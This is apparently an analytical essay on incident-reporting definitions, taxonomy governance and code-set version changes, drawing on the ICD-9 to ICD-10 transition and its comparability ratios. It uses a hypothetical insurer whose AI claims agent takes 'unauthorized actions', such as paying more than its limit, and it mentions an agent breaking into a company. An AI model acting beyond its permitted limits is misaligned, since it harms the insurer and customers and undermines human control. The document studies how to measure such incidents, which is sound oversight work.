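OpenAI's proposal is more than a public-relations gesture, since it would have made the company's own incident reportable. But it is closely fitted to the last embarrassing case and leaves out others that may be just as informative. GovAI, a research organization, recommends a broader rule that includes near misses and covers training, testing and internal use. This rule would catch more warnings but also bring in many trivial reports unless the state defines "near miss" carefully.

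The definitions may soon change. In November 2026 California's government recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The four outside experts named in the announcement are three professors and a former technology executive who also worked in the White House. Hoefer reports that a White House task force has put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a federal reporting process, which could add another definition. OpenAI has also published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Until the law catches up, companies largely decide what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

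### One official list or several

The AI Incident Database avoids some of these arguments because it hosts several taxonomies, but someone still has to decide which ones to admit. The database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets out seven principles. A taxonomy should be relevant to the incidents, rest on research or substantial experience, and have definitions clear enough to settle disputes. It should also be neutral, have an organization that will maintain it, come with a compatible licence, and be readable by software. The policy gives preference to taxonomies that somebody has already applied to the relevant incidents, which is a good way to discourage ones that nobody uses.

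The policy calls for neutral categories that describe incidents without blaming the parties involved. This is harder than the policy suggests, because a category such as "inadequate testing by the developer" identifies a cause and also criticises the developer. Excluding every category of that kind would bias the database towards explanations in which nobody did anything wrong.

People with an ongoing commitment to classifying incidents can ask how to take part in the database's decisions. This gives influence to those who do the work and know where the categories fail, but it leaves out most people harmed by the incidents. The policy also includes no promise to publish the reasons for a rejection.

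Several taxonomies can't replace a legal definition, because a developer facing a deadline has to know whether it must report an incident. Sidhu and colleagues therefore argue that jurisdictions must eventually reconcile their definitions, while taxonomies can differ because they answer different questions. That seems right. A state could use one broad definition to decide what companies must report, then let researchers sort the reports in several ways, though the researchers would need access to more than yearly totals.

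### A workable procedure

The reporting threshold creates legal duties, so the legislature should keep control of it. A standing committee could maintain the finer codes and examples beneath the threshold and recommend changes to it. An industry body for home insurers could maintain its list of denial reasons in much the same way.

1. **Accept proposals at any time.** Anyone can submit one, with suggested wording and at least one real or realistic case. The committee replies within 90 days, even if only to ask for more evidence.
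2. **Try the wording on old cases.** Two people who did not write the proposal apply it independently to perhaps 100 past incidents, including near misses. The committee publishes how many would become reportable, how many would drop out, and where the coders disagreed.
3. **Publish the reasons.** The committee states which questions it settled by evidence and which by a judgment about cost, stigma or authority. It also keeps the drafts, the votes and the dissenting opinions, unlike the officials who revised ICD.
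4. **Give affected people seats.** For AI incidents these might include a company that an agent broke into and a maintainer of open-source software. For the insurers' list, they should include customers who have had claims denied. The committee should pay them, because the companies' representatives will attend on a salary.
5. **Let the rated advise but not vote.** Developers can propose changes, supply data and publish objections, but they have no vote on categories that determine their own duties or ratings.
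6. **Use provisional categories.** If the evidence is thin but the problem looks serious, the committee can adopt a category for two years, on the same terms as the insurer's provisional denial codes.

The voting rule strongly affects how easily developers can block a change. Suppose a committee has 15 members, five of them from developers, and a change needs two thirds of the votes, or ten. Six members can block it, so the developers need only one ally. If the developers have no vote, a change needs seven of the remaining ten votes, and four members can block it.

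Campaigns can still distort the process, since a company or an advocacy group could arrange thousands of identical comments. The committee should answer each distinct argument once and ignore how many people sent it, unless the question is whether a title offends the people it describes.

Confidentiality is a harder problem because incident reports can reveal security weaknesses. The committee may have to publish altered or summarized cases, which would make outsiders less able to check its reasoning. A few independent reviewers with access to the originals could confirm that the published versions are fair.

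Developers will object that they understand their systems best, which is often true. A committee that never listened to them might write a definition of deception that covers every wrong answer a model gives about itself. The right to a published reply should prevent most such mistakes. But that right won't help if developers respond to losing their votes by sharing less information, so the law has to require them to supply past cases.

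## Changing the code set without losing the record of the past

After a committee approves a new version of a code set, everyone who uses the code set has to adopt the new version, and figures from before and after the change should still be comparable. In medicine, adopting a new version has sometimes taken decades.

### Why American hospitals kept ICD-9 until 2015

In 1979, the United States began using ICD-9 to code deaths and a more detailed American version, ICD-9-CM, to code hospital stays. Death records moved to ICD-10 in 1999, but hospitals kept ICD-9-CM until 1 October 2015. If the 81-year-old patient with heart failure had died in 2010, her hospital stay and her death would have received codes from different revisions of ICD.

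Death statistics were easier to move because few organizations had to change. The country also had less choice, since WHO membership requires it to report causes of death (Skurka and Watzlaf, 2021). The move still took seven years. Most of that time went into rewriting the coding software and the tables it uses to select the underlying cause, according to Anderson's *Implementation of ICD-11 for mortality* (2023).

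Hospital codes had spread much further. NCVHS's *ICD-11 Key Facts* (2023), a paper from the committee that advises the US health department on statistics, notes that many American programs and processes depend on ICD. Hospitals needed the codes to sort patients into payment groups, and insurers used them in contracts and in the software that checks claims. A hospital couldn't switch alone, because insurers would have rejected claims in codes their software didn't recognize. Insurers had little reason to switch before hospitals did. Economists call it lock-in when everyone stays with an old system because nobody gains by switching alone. Switching also meant that staff had to learn roughly 69,000 diagnosis codes instead of about 14,000.

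The government tried to solve the problem by setting one date for everybody, but it kept postponing that date. A January 2009 rule required the new codes from October 2013, and a 2012 rule delayed the requirement to October 2014 (Skurka, 2021). In 2014, Congress delayed it by another year.

The delays penalized organizations that had prepared on time, which gives organizations a good reason to prepare late for the next revision. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) reports that one hospital system expected its training costs to rise from $300,000 to $450,000 because of the 2014 delay. At an emergency meeting, organizations estimated that the delay would cost them up to an extra $5–10 million, partly because they had to maintain two versions of their software.

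### What the switch cost

Forecasts of the cost varied widely. In 2004 the research organization RAND estimated a one-time national cost of $425 million to $1.15 billion. In 2008 the consultancy Nachimson Advisors, working for medical associations, forecast about $83,000 for a practice with three doctors, or nearly $28,000 per doctor.

A survey of 276 small practices, taken several months before the switch, found average spending of $3,430 per provider. Comparing this figure with the forecast exaggerates the forecasters' error, because the survey left out the costs of slower work and delayed payments, which the forecast included. Kusnoor and colleagues found too little evidence to calculate what the switch cost the country.

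Coding slowed after the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10. One analysis of inpatient records found that coders needed 43.7 minutes per record in October 2015 and 37.5 minutes by July 2016. In February 2016, their productivity was still 20% below an earlier ICD-9 figure. In another survey, 60% of 360 practices reported no change in monthly revenue, and most of the others reported a drop of up to 20%.

The statistics also changed abruptly at the switch. Among Medicare's hospital patients, recorded psychoses rose by 10.9% and recorded irregular heartbeats fell by 8.9%. Kusnoor and colleagues found no significant evidence of overall harm or benefit, but few of the studies they reviewed covered longer-term effects, so they could easily have missed slow benefits from more detailed codes.

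### American plans for ICD-11

The United States could again end up using two revisions of the ICD at once. Anderson's 2023 schedule for death records put a comparison of ICD-10 and ICD-11 in 2026–27 and the switch to ICD-11 no earlier than January 2028, while hospitals have no date for switching.

NCVHS's *Urgent Need for a Central Coordinating Entity for Planning and Adopting ICD-11* (2024) asked the US health department to put one office in charge of ICD-11 for patients' records. The committee complained that the department had not followed up on its 2019 and 2021 advice. A year later, the United States was still exploring whether and how to adopt ICD-11, according to RACmonitor's *ICD-11 in 2025*.

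Meanwhile, officials keep adding to the old version. The agenda for CDC's September meeting, *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee Virtual Meeting* (2026), included proposed codes for electric shock drowning and floppy eyelid syndrome. Avalere Health's *ICD-10 C&M Committee 2026 Spring Meeting* reports that some changes from the March meeting may not take effect until October 2027. These updates are useful to doctors now, but they also make the old version easier to keep using.

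### Coding the same deaths twice

Statisticians link two versions of a code set by bridge coding, which means coding the same cases under both. For each category they then calculate a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = cases under the new version / cases under the old version

*Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) studied the 1999 American change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 using 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, 80% of that year's total. Old figures were corrected by multiplying them by the comparability ratio. The table applies the paper's ratios to the national counts for 1998 (the last year of ICD-9) and 1999.

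| | Influenza and pneumonia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the 1996 sample, under ICD-9 | 72,371 | 19,121 |
| The same sample, under ICD-10 | 50,526 | 29,707 |
| Comparability ratio | 0.698 | 1.554 |
| All deaths in 1998, under ICD-9 | 91,871 | 22,725 |
| The 1998 count multiplied by the ratio | 64,144 | about 35,300 |
| All deaths in 1999, under ICD-10 | 63,686 | about 44,500 |
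| Change without correction | −31% | +96% |
| Change with correction | −0.7% | +26% |

A coding rule had changed, and without the correction it would look as if the country had prevented almost a third of its pneumonia deaths in one year. When a certificate lists pneumonia together with a condition that can lead to it, such as a stroke, coders using ICD-10 must far more often select the other condition as the underlying cause.

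The rise in recorded Alzheimer's deaths came from a change in how the ICD classifies wording. ICD-9 put deaths from "Alzheimer's-type dementia" in a separate category, presenile dementia, while ICD-10 classifies any mention of Alzheimer's as Alzheimer's disease.

The remaining 26% is still too high, because the ratio was out of date by 1999. Deaths under presenile dementia rose from 11,877 in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998, so more and more deaths were waiting to move. Anderson and colleagues estimated that a ratio based on 1998 deaths would be at least 1.69, and that one based on 1999 deaths could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. With a ratio in that last range, the real rise was only 3–9%. (The final ratios in CDC's *Comparability ratio*, 0.6974 and 1.5812, still rest on the deaths of 1996.)

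A ratio corrects totals but not individual records. For kidney cancer the ratio was 1, with 9,521 deaths under each version, but the published standard error implies that roughly 220 deaths left the category and about as many others joined it. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* used about 2.3 million deaths coded under both versions to estimate what share of the deaths in an ICD-9 category would be found in the matching ICD-10 category. The share ranged from 26% to 100%. CDC also warns against applying national ratios to particular ages, races or sexes, since the mix of deaths within a category may differ between groups.

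### The claims agent before and after a new version

The home insurer can use the same method. Suppose it has a second code set for what went wrong in claims that customers or handlers dispute. There are about 3,300 of these claims a year. In version 1, "unauthorized action" means the claims agent did something without permission, such as paying more than its limit. Version 2 adds attempts that the software blocked. The insurer counts 400 unauthorized actions in the last year of version 1 and 600 in the first year of version 2, and a manager wants to switch the agent off.

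The insurer randomly samples 1,000 disputed claims from past years and codes them under both versions. Version 1 gives 120 unauthorized actions and version 2 gives 180, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the old count of 400 by 1.5 gives 600, so there is no sign that the agent's behaviour got worse.

The ratio comes from a sample, so it has a margin of error. To calculate the margin, subtract 1.5 times each record's old count from its new count, where each count is 1 if the record has the code and 0 if not. The 120 records with the code under both versions give −0.5 each, the 60 with it only under version 2 give 1 each, and the rest give 0. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squares, divided by the old count:

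√(120 × 0.5² + 60 × 1²) / 120 ≈ 0.08

The true ratio is therefore probably between about 1.34 and 1.66. The margin would be wider if version 2 had also removed some records from the category. For example, if 30 records had left and 90 had joined, the ratio would still be 1.5, but its standard error would be 0.11.

The yearly counts also vary by chance. With that variation included, any count from about 500 to 700 in the first year of version 2 is compatible with no change in behaviour, so the insurer could easily miss a real rise of 10%. Double-coding 10,000 records would narrow the range only to about 520 to 680, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the yearly counts.

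Rare codes are much harder to link. If a code appears 8 times under version 1 and 12 times under version 2, the ratio is again 1.5, but the true value could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.1. Anderson and colleagues generally published no ratio when either count was below 20.

### Identifiers that keep their meaning

Even a correct code can mislead a reader who doesn't know which version of the code set it comes from. V10 means a personal history of cancer in ICD-9, but a cyclist injured in a collision with a pedestrian or an animal in ICD-10. If a hospital merged old and new records without noting the version, a reader could mistake a history of cancer for a cycling injury.

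SNOMED CT avoids this problem by following Cimino's rule that maintainers may retire an identifier but never reuse it. When SNOMED International's editors retire a concept, they mark it inactive but leave it in the files, so software can still read a twenty-year-old record. Each change adds a dated row instead of overwriting the old one.

When editors retire a concept, they usually record why and which active concept to use instead. If the concept duplicated another, the link marks the two as the same. If it was ambiguous, it may have links to several concepts, each marked as only possibly equivalent. Software can follow the first kind of link automatically, but somebody has to read the original record to choose among several possible successors.

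The insurer could do the same if it split "poor maintenance" into "ignored a known fault" and "has no maintenance records". It would retire the old code and list both new ones as possible successors. If it instead kept the old code for "ignored a known fault", an auditor would later take every old denial for missing records to mean that the customer had ignored a fault.

### What maps between versions lose

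A map is a table that gives the nearest new code for each old one. Using a map takes much less work than coding cases again, because nobody has to open them, but it can't supply detail that the old code left out. Death statistics under ICD-9 used one code for a heart attack, while ICD-10 has six, depending on which part of the heart is affected. Anyone converting the old code has to guess which part it was or choose "unspecified".

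Replacing several fine codes with one coarse code is safe only if nobody needs to recover the original codes. ICD-9 had three codes for high blood pressure without a known cause, and ICD-10 has only one. Mapping all three to the ICD-10 code and back produces a single ICD-9 code.

Some changes reorganize a whole area. ICD-9 grouped transport accidents by the type of vehicle, while ICD-10 groups them by the person who was hurt, such as a pedestrian or a car's occupant. Kusnoor and colleagues cite a study of billing records from Illinois in which 36% of the mappings for diagnosis codes were complex or ambiguous. A companion study found 55% for procedure codes.

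A map can also look perfect but miss the most important change. The pneumonia codes in ICD-9 and ICD-10 correspond closely, so a map would have moved every pneumonia death across and shown no break. The 30% fall came from a change in the rule for choosing among several conditions on one certificate, and only recoding the certificates could reveal it. Similarly, if the insurer keeps its codes but tells coders to enter the customer's most serious problem instead of the first one they find, a map will show no change.

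### Recoding old traces

Anderson and colleagues could code so many deaths twice because the government had stored the information from the death certificates electronically. They ran it through new software, which rejected about 20% of the records. People would have to code more than 450,000 of these by hand and had finished only 13,703 when the first results came out. The rejected records included many of the cases that need the most careful reading, such as maternal deaths and deaths after surgery.

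Language models can now read records that the older software could not. At the token price assumed earlier, the insurer could recode a full year of disputed claims under version 2 for about $17. It would then have the actual count for the old year and wouldn't need a ratio. It should keep the old codes alongside the new ones, because the old codes show what the insurer believed at the time and perhaps what it told the customer.

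This works only while the traces exist. Under the retention policy suggested earlier, the insurer would keep most full traces for six months and, after that, only a random 5% of those from ordinary cases. If a new category covers 1,200 ordinary cases a year, about 60 of them will be in the sample. The estimate for the whole year would have a margin of error of about 25% either way, which is enough to detect a doubling but not a modest trend.

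Privacy measures can remove the information coders need to apply a new code to old traces. Suppose version 2 adds a code for "ignored the customer's illness", but the insurer has deleted health details from its old traces. Coders will find few such cases in earlier years, so the agent will seem to have become less considerate on the day the insurer switched to version 2. If customers with serious complaints are more likely to ask the insurer to erase their data, the remaining traces will also make the agent's past performance look better than it was.

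### When the coder changes too

The coding model is likely to change more often than the code set. This has already happened in American death statistics, where the coding software changed without a new revision of ICD. CDC's *MedCoder* describes the new program, which is partly based on machine learning and replaced software the agency had used for decades. Anderson dates the change to 2022.

Changing the model and the code set together makes it hard to tell their effects apart. Suppose the insurer had done this with its 1,000 double-coded claims. It can separate the two by adding one more run:

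| Coding model | Code set | Unauthorized actions found |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Version 1 | 120 |
| New | Version 1 | 150 |
| New | Version 2 | 180 |

The new model accounts for a factor of 1.25 (150 / 120) and the new code set for a factor of 1.2 (180 / 150), which multiply to the ratio of 1.5. The new model might be finding real cases that the old one missed or raising false alarms, so people should check some of its 30 extra records.

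Software errors can distort ratios too. Anderson and colleagues found that deaths from bacterial infections of the blood in newborns fell by almost 9% under ICD-10, mainly because of mistakes in the new programs. They expected correcting the mistakes to turn the fall into a rise.

If an insurer rents its coding model from another company, it may lose access to the old model before anyone has compared it with the new one. The insurer can still compare the new model's codes with the ones it stored earlier, provided it kept the traces that the old model coded.

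Other models may also depend on the old codes. A classifier trained on version 1 will keep applying the version 1 definitions, and it has no examples of codes that are new in version 2. PLM-ICD, the hospital classifier, performed poorly even on codes that were merely rare. A fraud detector that takes the codes as input may have learned that "unauthorized action" usually meant money had left the company. If so, it may overestimate the risk when the code starts to include blocked attempts. The insurer can retrain both models on recoded traces, but if the traces are gone, it may have to keep running the models on version 1 codes until enough new cases accumulate.

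### A procedure for changing versions

The insurer could change its code set as follows.

1. **Stamp every record.** Each record carries the version of the code set, the coding model and its instructions, as well as the date. This is cheap at the time and often impossible to reconstruct later.
2. **Set aside a fixed reference sample.** The insurer keeps perhaps 2,000 traces for the long term, half of them chosen at random and half to include enough rare codes. It removes direct identifiers, limits access and establishes a legal basis for keeping them. Nobody may use these traces to train a model or write coding rules.
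3. **List every change.** For each old code, the list shows whether it stays, splits, merges or retires, and names any successors. Changes to the coding rules belong on the list too.
4. **Code the reference sample again.** The insurer changes the model first and the code set second, or the other way round, but never both in one run. People check a share of the records that moved.
5. **Publish the ratios.** They come from the random half of the sample, with margins of error. For codes with fewer than 20 records under either version, the insurer marks a break in the series instead.
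6. **Adjust contracts and alarms.** If the developer earns a bonus for fewer than 100 agent errors a month, and version 2 makes that code 1.5 times as common, the limit should become 150. Otherwise the developer has a financial reason to oppose a better definition.
7. **Switch everyone on one date.** Departments and suppliers that exchange records need the new version at the same time. The insurer should postpone the date only if a test shows that essential software will fail.
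8. **Recode the traces that remain.** The new codes go into a separate field, and models trained on the old ones get a fresh test before anyone relies on them again.

The reference sample will become outdated, as the 1996 deaths did for Alzheimer's disease. The insurer should therefore add a few hundred recent traces each year and compare their ratios with those from the original sample. If the ratios clearly differ, the mix of cases has changed, and the newer ratios are better for recent figures.

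Keeping the original traces is still worthwhile because errors accumulate when people link many versions. Suppose the insurer revises its list every year and each ratio has a standard error of 5%. After five revisions, the product of the five ratios has a standard error of about 11% (5% × √5) if the errors are independent. With the original traces, the insurer can code the same cases under the newest version and compare it directly with version 1, so the error depends on one comparison instead of five.
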